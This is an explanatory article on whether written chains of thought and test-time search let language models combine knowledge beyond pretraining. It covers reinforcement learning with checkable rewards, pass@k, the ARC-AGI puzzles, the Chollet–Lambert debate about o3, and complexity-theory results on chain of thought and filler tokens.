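# Can searching over written reasoning combine knowledge in ways that pretraining alone does not?

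## How language models answer, and what written reasoning adds

A large language model is a neural network that calculates what text is likely to come next in a document. Chatbots and coding assistants are built on this operation, and so are reasoning models, a newer kind of language model that writes out its working at length before stating an answer. Reasoning models solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier language models could not, and researchers disagree about why. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known puzzle test, argued in December 2024 that the written working is a search through possible procedures. Others attribute the improvement only to training the same network more and running it for longer.

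### Tokens and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are short, frequent strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Software divides the text into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers, and the network does arithmetic on those lists.

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each position in the text from the layer below and computes new lists, mixing in information from earlier positions. The top layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

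A layer can run many calculations in parallel, but the layers must run in order because each needs the output of the one below. A network with 80 layers therefore goes through 80 stages in sequence for every token, whether that token finishes a nursery rhyme or answers a hard sum. A longer question adds arithmetic to each stage but doesn't add stages, because engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network. Theorists have proved results about which problems need more sequential work than a fixed number of layers can do per token.

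### Pretraining and sampling

The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Facts, grammar and styles of argument end up in the weights because they help with prediction.

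The result is the pretrained model, which many papers call the base model. It is not yet an assistant. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training methods, gives the example of a quiz question about one country's capital. A pretrained model may respond with more questions about other capitals, because quizzes in its training text tend to continue that way. Developers usually address this by training the model further on instructions paired with good replies.

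A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. A program then usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. The temperature setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The program divides every score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, they have 94 and 6 percent at 0.5, and 67 and 33 percent at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

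### What a chain of thought adds

To generate more than one token, the program appends each chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so each new input includes everything the model has written so far. When the model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer, that input includes its working as well as any part of the answer already written.

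A language model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. A model that answers at once has almost no room for intermediate work, but one that writes out its reasoning can first record that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both. It can then subtract 6 from each of the first two counts, leaving 27 and 14, and add those to get 41. Each step is easy for a forward pass once the earlier results are in the text.

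The loop gets around the fixed depth. A later pass can look up numbers that the network computed at earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layer beneath it produced. A result that first appears at the top of the stack can therefore return to the bottom only as a written token, and the whole stack can then work on it again. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 1,000 passes through the stack, each building on the last, and leaves a record in words. An ordinary chain provides both the extra computation and the written record, so separating their effects takes special experiments.

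Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. In 2022 researchers found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the line "Let's think step by step", made existing models much better at complex tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued that the methods developed from this finding relied on reasoning written by people, which is expensive to collect and may limit a model to human ways of solving a problem. It instead let the model produce its own chains and rewarded the ones that worked.

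### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With checkable rewards, an automatic test scores each attempt by whether its answer is right. Many papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In one pass on the counting problem, the model samples eight chains. Two end in 41, the correct answer. Four end in 47 because they count the 6 shared multiples once instead of leaving them out, and two end in 53 because they count them twice. A checking program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives the two correct chains a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

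DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization, then measures how good each chain's reward is relative to the group's results on this problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the chain's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right chain scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong chain scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the two right chains and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these scores and with a cap on how much one update can change. Chains that leave out the shared multiples are now slightly more likely on this problem, and probably on similar ones. The updated model then writes the next batch of chains, and the cycle repeats.

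If all eight chains had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the update would have been zero. Verma makes the same point about groups in which every chain is right. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it this way.

The reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) formalizes this with one variable for whether the chain is sound and another for whether the final answer is right, and only the second affects the reward. Suppose one of the two right chains had counted 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. The two errors would cancel, so the chain would still end in 41 and get the same reward as the careful chain. Training on many problems can still favor sound chains, because errors don't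 reliably cancel like this.

DeepSeek-AI applied the method directly to a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 chains per question. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The chains grew much longer during training and began to include checks of earlier steps and fresh starts, although the reward depended only on the answer and the format.

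### Evaluators, test-time search and pass@k

The checking program in the worked example is an evaluator, meaning anything that scores candidates. A proof checker is another, as is a set of unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected output. Less exact evaluators include a second network trained to grade answers, the model's own judgement of its work, and a majority vote among the answers. Evaluators are not equally trustworthy. A vote among the eight chains above would pick the wrong answer, 47. Voting often helps, though. On AIME, the score of DeepSeek's model rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent when the most common of several answers counted.

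An evaluator can still be used after training, when the weights no longer change. Test-time search means producing several candidate chains or steps for one problem and using a signal to choose, extend or drop them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts even the simple vote as search, because voting samples many paths and selects among their endpoints. A single long chain can look somewhat like search when the model tries one approach, gives it up and starts another, but no outside program keeps or discards anything.

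To measure what repeated attempts can achieve, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. For each problem, draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are right. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

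where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized groups that contain no right answer at all. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Two of the eight chains are right, so pass@1 is 2/8, or 25 percent. Eight chains form 28 different pairs, 15 of which contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 13/28, or 46 percent. They form 70 different groups of four, 15 of which contain no right answer, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79 percent. With more samples, pass@k can be estimated for larger values of k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same success rate, 50 right answers out of 200, where pass@10 is about 94 percent.

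Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. Pass@k at a large k is closer to measuring the model's coverage, the set of problems it can solve at least once within the allotted samples. The best settings for the two can differ. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps only when there are many tries.

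A high pass@k is of little use without a way to tell which answer is right. Chen and colleagues had a model write 100 programs for each of 164 programming problems. Choosing programs by unit tests solved 77.5 percent of the problems. Choosing from samples of the same kind by the model's own average token probability solved 44.5 percent, not far above the 37.7 percent for a single attempt. The samples often included a correct program that choosing by probability missed.

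### A puzzle that is hard to memorise

On an ordinary exam, it is hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or was trained on a very similar question. Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019 to avoid this problem. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with up to ten colours.

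A simple made-up puzzle, along the lines of one in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), goes like this. In the first pair, the input has a blue square outline with one black cell inside it and a stray red cell to the right. The output is the same except that the inner cell is yellow. In the second pair the blue outline is a wide rectangle around three black cells, and all three are yellow in the output. The new grid contains a larger, irregular blue outline. The rule is evidently to fill whatever the blue shape encloses with yellow and to leave everything else alone, and a single wrong cell fails the puzzle. A language model can receive the grids as digits. In the coding that *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) uses, 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 4 is yellow, and the first pair looks like this:

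```
input        output
1 1 1 0 0    1 1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0 2    1 4 1 0 2
1 1 1 0 0    1 1 1 0 0
```

Real puzzles vary widely. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) shows one in which a green line has to grow until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall, and another in which a big object has to shrink and take on the colour of some scattered dots. In ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, rules interact. In one of its puzzles, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes.

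The puzzles are designed to resist memorisation. People made them by hand, each with a different logic, and the organisers keep the official scoring set private. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, too few for statistical pattern-matching. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and being inside something, so knowing many facts gives no advantage. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that GPT-3, a large pretrained model from 2020, scored 0 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, while two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private ones.

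A search can also use the example pairs to check candidate solutions, which makes ARC well suited to test-time search. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and had the model debug the most promising ones. This method scored 42 percent on ARC.

The protection against memorisation has weakened since. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Scores have also risen steeply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in that year's competition,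 and the best reached 91.25 percent.

### Four sizes of recombination

Knowledge recombination means joining facts, skills or methods a model already has into a combination it was not trained on. Some combinations are much harder than others, and success at an easy one is weak evidence that a model can manage a hard one.

The simplest way to combine knowledge is to join two facts. Suppose one training document states that Mozart was born in Salzburg, and another states that Salzburg is on the river Salzach. When asked which river runs through Mozart's birthplace, a model may write down the town first and then the river. It may also join the facts inside the network without writing the intermediate step, which is called latent composition. Some training document probably states outright that the Salzach runs through Mozart's birthplace, so careful experiments use invented people and places.

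Combining two skills is harder than using either alone. A model might learn in separate exercises to reverse a list of words and to replace each word with its first letter, and then face a task that requires both in a set order. Ten skills make 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, counting repeats, so a model that handles long combinations after training only on short ones has learned something about combining skills in general.

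In the third case, the model needs a whole procedure for an unfamiliar task, as in ARC. It isn't told which skills a puzzle requires, or how many, so it has to choose them, put them in order and test the result against the examples.

The largest is a new scientific result, such as a proof that uses a method from one branch of mathematics to settle an open question in another. There is no stored answer to compare it with, so the evaluator has to be a proof checker, an experiment or the judgement of specialists. A proof checker can show that the result is correct, but someone still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new, because the decisive idea may come from an obscure paper in the pretraining text.

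## The search argument and the extra-computation argument

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, that December. A preview version of o3 solved most of a set of ARC puzzles that earlier language models had almost entirely failed. The same day, Chollet argued in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 searches for a new procedure while it works on each puzzle. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied that o3 could be a language model with more training, writing one long chain of reasoning at a time. OpenAI had published very little about how o3 works, so both explanations were partly guesswork.

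### Chollet's argument

The argument starts from Chollet's earlier description, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, of a language model as a store of "vector programs". These are small operations, such as rephrasing a text in a given poet's style, that the network holds as patterns of numbers rather than lines of code. A prompt works like a search query that fetches one of them. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Chollet adds that the store is continuous, so a slightly reworded prompt fetches a program that behaves almost the same way.

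Fetching a stored program can produce great skill at any task that the training data covers well. Chollet then assumes that fetching fails when no stored program fits the task. His evidence was ARC, where four years of larger models and more data had raised the score only from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. Long before that, crude programs that tried one combination of grid operations after another had scored as high as 50 percent.

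Chollet argued that a system needs a stock of reusable programs and a way to combine them into a program for each new task. He thought language models had more than enough programs but couldn't combine them.

The earlier puzzle, in which the inside of a blue outline turns yellow, shows what combining knowledge could mean. Solving it takes three familiar steps: find the blue cells, find the black cells that have no route to the edge of the grid, and change the colour of those black cells. A model could have learned each step without ever seeing them in this sequence. If it writes the sequence down and then applies it to the new grid, the text works as a program in ordinary language. Chollet claims that this text, the chain of thought, is itself the recombined knowledge.

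Chollet proposed that o3 searches for the right chain among a vast number of possible ones, presumably guided by an evaluator model, and perhaps in a way similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and spends more time on the moves that have looked best so far. In a search over chains, the pretrained network would propose alternative next steps, avoiding most of the useless ones, and the evaluator would estimate which unfinished chains were worth continuing.

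Chollet said he could only speculate about the details of o3. He called the store of programs his "mental model", and he hedged his claims about the evaluator and the comparison with AlphaZero. But he concluded, without hedging, that o3 searches over natural-language programs and that this search fixes the inability of language models to recombine knowledge at test time.

That conclusion depends heavily on the presumed search. Three months earlier, in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize had argued that a written chain lets a model combine programs it has learned, while a single inference can only reapply them. It still judged that o1 had moved only from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. OpenAI's o3 differed in its score and in the search that supposedly produced it. In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), ARC Prize later listed o1 under "no search"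 and the o3 preview under "search + sampling", but acknowledged that OpenAI's secrecy meant it had to speculate.

### The scores

ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 semi-private puzzles, which are unpublished but are sent to companies' servers when ARC Prize tests commercial models. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. On 400 public puzzles, the scores were 82.8 and 91.5 percent. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, each semi-private puzzle cost about $27 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. A person would do the same work for about $5 per puzzle.

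Other models scored between GPT-4o's 5 percent and o3's result, so the rise was less sudden than it looks from those two scores alone. Lambert's *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) reproduces scores from ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop: 21 percent for o1-preview, 32 percent for o1 at its high setting and about 50 percent for o1 pro. That pattern fits a gradual increase in training and computation at least as well as it fits a new search mechanism that first appeared in o3.

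OpenAI had also trained the preview model on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. These show the format and many of the ideas used in the test, though they aren't the test puzzles themselves. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training contributed because it had no version of the model without this training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next April had no direct ARC training and scored 41 and 53 percent at two settings. Those scores don't show how much the training contributed either, because the released version was a different model with less computation available, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains.

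### Two weaknesses that Chollet named

Chollet had long favoured program search guided by a neural network, but he had meant programs that a computer can run. Running a Python program on the example inputs shows whether it produces the example outputs. A program in ordinary language needs a model to carry it out and, according to him, another model to judge it. That judgement can be wrong on unfamiliar tasks, where the search matters most.

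Chollet's other concern was training data. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, whereas he believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. If so, o3 couldn't learn to reason in a new area by itself.

DeepSeek's work soon weakened this second concern. Its R1-Zero model learned from checkable rewards alone, without human-labelled chains, and scored 14 percent on the semi-private ARC puzzles. R1, which was trained with such chains, scored 15.8 percent. ARC Prize concluded that accurate reasoning doesn't require human labels in areas where answers are easy to check, but still thought labels were necessary elsewhere.

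### Lambert's argument

In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert originally guessed that o1 used search, writing several candidates for each reasoning step, scoring them and continuing from the best. He withdrew this guess in December 2024 in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* and explained how OpenAI could have built o1 without any search at test time.

On this account, all of the search happens during reinforcement learning, which makes useful habits such as checking a result more common. When a user later asks a question, the model writes one chain from beginning to end. Lambert had seen a small version of this training effect when his group left a run going for much longer than usual, and phrases such as "wait, let me check that" appeared several times in a chain.

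Lambert also had to explain a graph in which o1's accuracy rises with the amount of computation at test time, which seems to imply that OpenAI can control how much o1 searches. He pointed out that a developer could produce the same kind of graph without that control by letting the model answer each question many times, grouping the answers by length and plotting each group's accuracy.

For o3, he turned to the token counts. Chollet had taken the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle as the mark of a search that explores an enormous number of paths. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle, which is far too many for one chain. But there were 1,024 samples per puzzle, so each sample comes to about 56,000 tokens, a believable length for a single chain. The same division for the six-sample run, which used 33.5 million tokens, also gives about 56,000. On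 these puzzles, then, the expensive setting looks like the cheap one repeated about 170 times. (The figures for the public puzzles are less regular.)

With this arithmetic, the main observation that seemed to require a tree search no longer does. A search is still possible, because it could also use 56,000 tokens per sample. Lambert added that o3 came only about three months after o1, so the simplest explanation was the same design and training at a larger scale. He was speculating too, and said that much about o3 was uncertain.

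Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who blogs as antirez, made a related argument from DeepSeek-R1, a model that outsiders could inspect. R1 is an ordinary next-token model with no separate part for symbolic reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone, and another project, S1, needed only about 1,000 examples to get complex reasoning out of a pretrained model. Sanfilippo took this as a hint that pretraining had already created the representations that reasoning needs. He thought o1 and o3 were very likely built the same way.

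He is right about the design of R1, but the design doesn't settle the question, because a next-token model can write down an idea, test it and reject it in ordinary text. Chollet agreed that pretraining supplies the pieces but denied that an ordinary language model can put them together for a new task.

### What OpenAI's researchers said

OpenAI's researchers consistently described o1 as a single model. Blaho (2024), who summarised a question session with the o1 team the day after the model's release, recorded that o1 is a model trained to write long chains of thought, "not a 'system'". OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's habits, such as trying another approach when the current one fails, to reinforcement learning.

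Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker programs that plan ahead, compared o1 with tree search in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said Monte Carlo tree search worked well for Go but not for poker, and that o1's way of thinking for longer was much more general. The team had discussed at length how to make a model notice its mistakes and go back. It then tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and these abilities appeared. His colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted that he would ever see a next-token model show them.

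The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that another OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the o-series were still "just" language models and attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning. Lambert told Interconnects readers that many people at OpenAI had approved when he withdrew his first theory.

The company had commercial reasons to reveal little, and none of these statements explains how it combined the samples on ARC. They make a hidden tree search unlikely, but they don't rule out other kinds of search in o3. In OpenAI's October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, Ahmed El-Kishky described "thinking" as exploring different avenues within the chain of thought, getting some feedback and continuing. That is close to what Chollet meant by search, except that it happens in one stream of text and needs no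 second model.

### Whether a vote counts as search

Lambert's version still includes 1,024 samples per puzzle and some way to choose among them. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, both thought OpenAI chose the most common answer. Even a simple vote is test-time search in the broad sense. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, first called the method brute force and then settled on "heuristic search", because a trained network generates the candidates intelligently. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, lists majority voting as a form of verification.

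Voting, though, does much less than the evaluator in Chollet's argument. It compares answers only after every chain is complete, so it can't improve a chain's next step or transfer a good idea from one chain to another. If the o3 preview relied on voting, any new combination of knowledge must have arisen inside the individual chains.

OpenAI's results for o1 on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition, help separate the two contributions.

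| Method | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Most common answer of 64 | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 by a learned scorer | not reported | 93% |

Voting raised GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points, and a single o1 chain did far better than a vote over 64 GPT-4o answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from how reinforcement learning had changed the chains. The learned scorer still raised o1's score a good deal, so an outside evaluator can be valuable even if it isn't the main cause of the improvement. Brown notes that voting stops helping before 100 samples.

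The ARC scores are consistent with this. The preview model already reached 75.7 percent with six samples, and using roughly 170 times as much computation added about 12 points.

### Mitchell's doubts

Mitchell said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 had solved the puzzles, and she didn't take a side between Chollet and Lambert. She mainly asked whether o3 had solved them in the intended way. She had liked ARC because it was meant to require little practice and little computation. Training on 300 ARC puzzles and drawing 1,024 samples went against the spirit of the benchmark.

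Mitchell also doubted that a right answer shows a grasp of the general idea. She gave the example of a network DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. The network scored very highly, but it played badly when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action went with which arrangement of pixels, and nothing as general as "paddle" or "ball". A model might solve an ARC puzzle in a similarly narrow way. To find out, she proposed testing variations on the same puzzle and the same concepts in other settings.

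She considered 100 test puzzles too few for strong conclusions. A score of 75.7 percent on 100 puzzles has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too large for that to cast doubt on it, but the difference between the two o3 settings is less certain. Her question about abstraction is harder to dismiss, because a model that has memorised many kinds of puzzle rule could get the same score as one that builds rules as it goes.

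### Three places where search could happen

Much of the disagreement arises because "search" can mean search outside the model, within a chain of thought or during training. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a clear example of each. It compares two systems on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

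Search can also run outside the model, with a separate program that produces candidates and chooses among them. For its entry in the contest, OpenAI gave o1 more training on programming and called the result o1-ioi. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on random test inputs that it had also written, and grouped together the programs whose outputs matched. It then ranked the groups using a method that engineers had designed, which relied partly on a learned scorer, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for choosing 50 at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so the samples contained many good solutions that the selection had missed.

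A model can search within one chain of reasoning by trying an approach, testing it and changing course in the text it writes. OpenAI found that in programming contests o3 often wrote a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs, a strategy engineers had not designed. It scored 396 points with 50 submissions per problem. Some selection still happened outside the chain, since OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 could run its code in these contests, so Chollet's worry about execution doesn't apply to every task.

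Search can happen during training, through the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI credits with o3's checking strategy. Because o3 also had more training and newer data than o1-ioi, we can't tell how much of the difference between them came from moving the search inside the chain of thought. DeepSeek's researchers tried adding tree search to their model but gave it up.

Lambert is probably right that o3 had no tree search around it. But search during training can't by itself explain success on a new puzzle. Training can teach a model useful habits, but it can't search for the solution to a puzzle it doesn't include. If the puzzle needs a new combination, the model has to assemble it at test time, either by trying things out in the chain or by getting it right straight away. Chollet could therefore be right about recombination even if he was wrong about tree search. In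 *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still treat the chain as a natural-language program, though they now say that its success depends on how well pretraining covered the subject.

### Three meanings of "pretraining alone"

Whether written reasoning adds anything to pretraining also depends on what a pretrained model is allowed to do. In the October 2024 talk, for example, OpenAI's Giambattista Parascandolo described an early experiment in which he gave GPT-3 a long list of household items and asked how many there were. The model answered 20, but the correct answer was 14.

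- **One forward pass.** GPT-3 gave the right answer a probability of only 2 percent when it had to respond at once. If "pretraining alone" means this, written reasoning clearly adds something, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it.
- **One chain from the pretrained model.** When Parascandolo told GPT-3 to break the problem down, it went through the items one by one and reached 14. He hadn't trained it any further. Here the written steps made the difference, and reinforcement learning had no part in it.
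- **Anything the model produces in very many samples.** At 2 percent per attempt, 100 immediate answers would include a correct one about 87 percent of the time. By this standard GPT-3 could already solve the problem without any reasoning, although a vote would still have chosen a wrong answer.

The last meaning sets the hardest test, because the reasoning model has to solve problems that the pretrained model practically never solves. The test needs a fixed number of samples, since even a model that picks tokens at random will eventually produce any text. It also gives the pretrained model credit for lucky guesses, so a fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

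Chollet mostly had the first meaning in mind, since he contrasted o3 with language models that respond in a single generation. Sanfilippo's argument is closer to the last, because he was asking what pretraining had already made possible. Both could be right if a pretrained model contains all the necessary pieces and occasionally combines them correctly, but only a reasoning model does so often enough to be useful.

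The table compares what the two views predict. The extra-computation view is that the gains come from more training and longer runs of the same network, without a new ability to recombine knowledge.

| Kind of evidence | Search and recombination | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of what written steps can reach | Steps help because later ones can use recorded results | Steps help because they allow more calculations in sequence |
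| Joining separately learned facts | Writing down the linking fact makes combinations possible that fail in one pass | More training lets the network join the facts without writing |
| Replacing the words with filler tokens | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain remains |
| Training on combinations of skills | Models go on to solve longer and unfamiliar combinations | Gains stay close to the combinations in training |
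| Trained models against their pretrained versions | New solutions appear, or solutions that were very rare become easy to find | The pretrained model catches up when it has enough samples |
| Explicit search against one long chain | A good evaluator adds solutions that longer chains miss | One long chain does as well for the same computation |
| Puzzles built to be new | Scores hold up on rules unlike those in training | Scores depend on practice with similar puzzles |
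| Mathematics and research | Some results join known methods in ways that nobody had tried | Results stay close to methods in the existing literature |

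## Theory: what written steps and search can reach

Both sides of the debate accept that written steps give a model more computation, but they disagree about whether the content of the steps also matters. Theorists have studied this by asking which problems a transformer, the layered design behind nearly all language models, can solve at all with and without intermediate text. Other results concern how many attempts a search needs to find a right answer and how accurate its evaluator has to be.

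### What one forward pass can compute

Suppose someone has a row of five cups and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, such as "swap the first and third" or "move the last to the front". They could find where each cup ends up by applying the instructions in order. Several people could share the work, because two consecutive rearrangements can be combined into one. But a longer list would still need more rounds of combining, about 10 for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is.

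Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how long the computation takes when gates work in parallel wherever possible. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when the depth is the same for inputs of every length, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length, and a gate may output the majority value of any number of bits. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without first writing out intermediate steps.

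TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers, but the cup problem is probably outside it. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. Theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained.

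The limit is even tighter if the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such a transformer can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and these have no majority gates. These circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

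### What changes when the model writes

Merrill and Sabharwal then let the transformer write intermediate tokens and read them back. The problems it can solve depend on how the number of these tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
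| About n | All regular languages, including the cup problem, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so 120 states are enough to track them. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It includes most problems that everyday algorithms solve, such as finding a route through a network.

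In symbols, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) contains everything that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE is defined the same way for memory. The left side matters most here. To prove it, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To recover the current contents of a memory cell, a later pass finds the latest token that records a write to that cell.

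Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits. Their transformer writes the output of one gate per token, so T tokens are enough for any circuit with T gates, however deep it is. They point out that writing a result back as input resets its depth to zero.

Very short chains add little because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one whose tokens are consistent. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 such tokens can form more than any circuit could try.

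To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup problem. A model trained to give only the final answer was right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. A second model, which wrote the arrangement after each instruction, did well. A third was trained to predict the same intermediate arrangements but never used its predictions as input. It couldn't solve the problem, even though it had the same information during training as the second model. On problems of this type, the benefit comes from reusing the written results, and training on worked examples doesn't replace that.

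### Filler tokens allow wider computation but no longer chains of it

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can also give a model extra positions to compute at. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, studied a problem where this should help. The task is to decide whether any three short number codes in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. Twelve codes make 66 pairs. With one dot per pair, each dot's position can hold the sum of its pair, and the next layer can check for all 66 pairs at once whether a third code cancels the sum.

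Problems in which a step depends on an earlier result don't get this benefit. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC0, even if the number of fillers grows as a power of the input length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that such a transformer can reach all of TC0, or all of AC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of digits. In the paper's construction, some fillers stand for the gates of a circuit and others for its wires, so adding fillers makes the circuit wider. Each layer of the circuit takes two transformer layers, so making the circuit deeper requires more transformer layers.

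"More computation" can therefore mean more arithmetic or more serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. A hundred dots and a hundred tokens of reasoning take roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but a dot is the same token whatever the network has just calculated, so it can't carry a result back to the network's first layer. For serial computation, the model has to write tokens that depend on what it has calculated. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can record about 17 bits.

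This undercuts the simplest version of the extra-computation view, in which only the number of tokens matters. It doesn't show that the tokens have to be sensible English, because any code that later passes can read would work. In experiments, older commercial models gained nothing from filler tokens on standard tests, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains in newer open-weight models.

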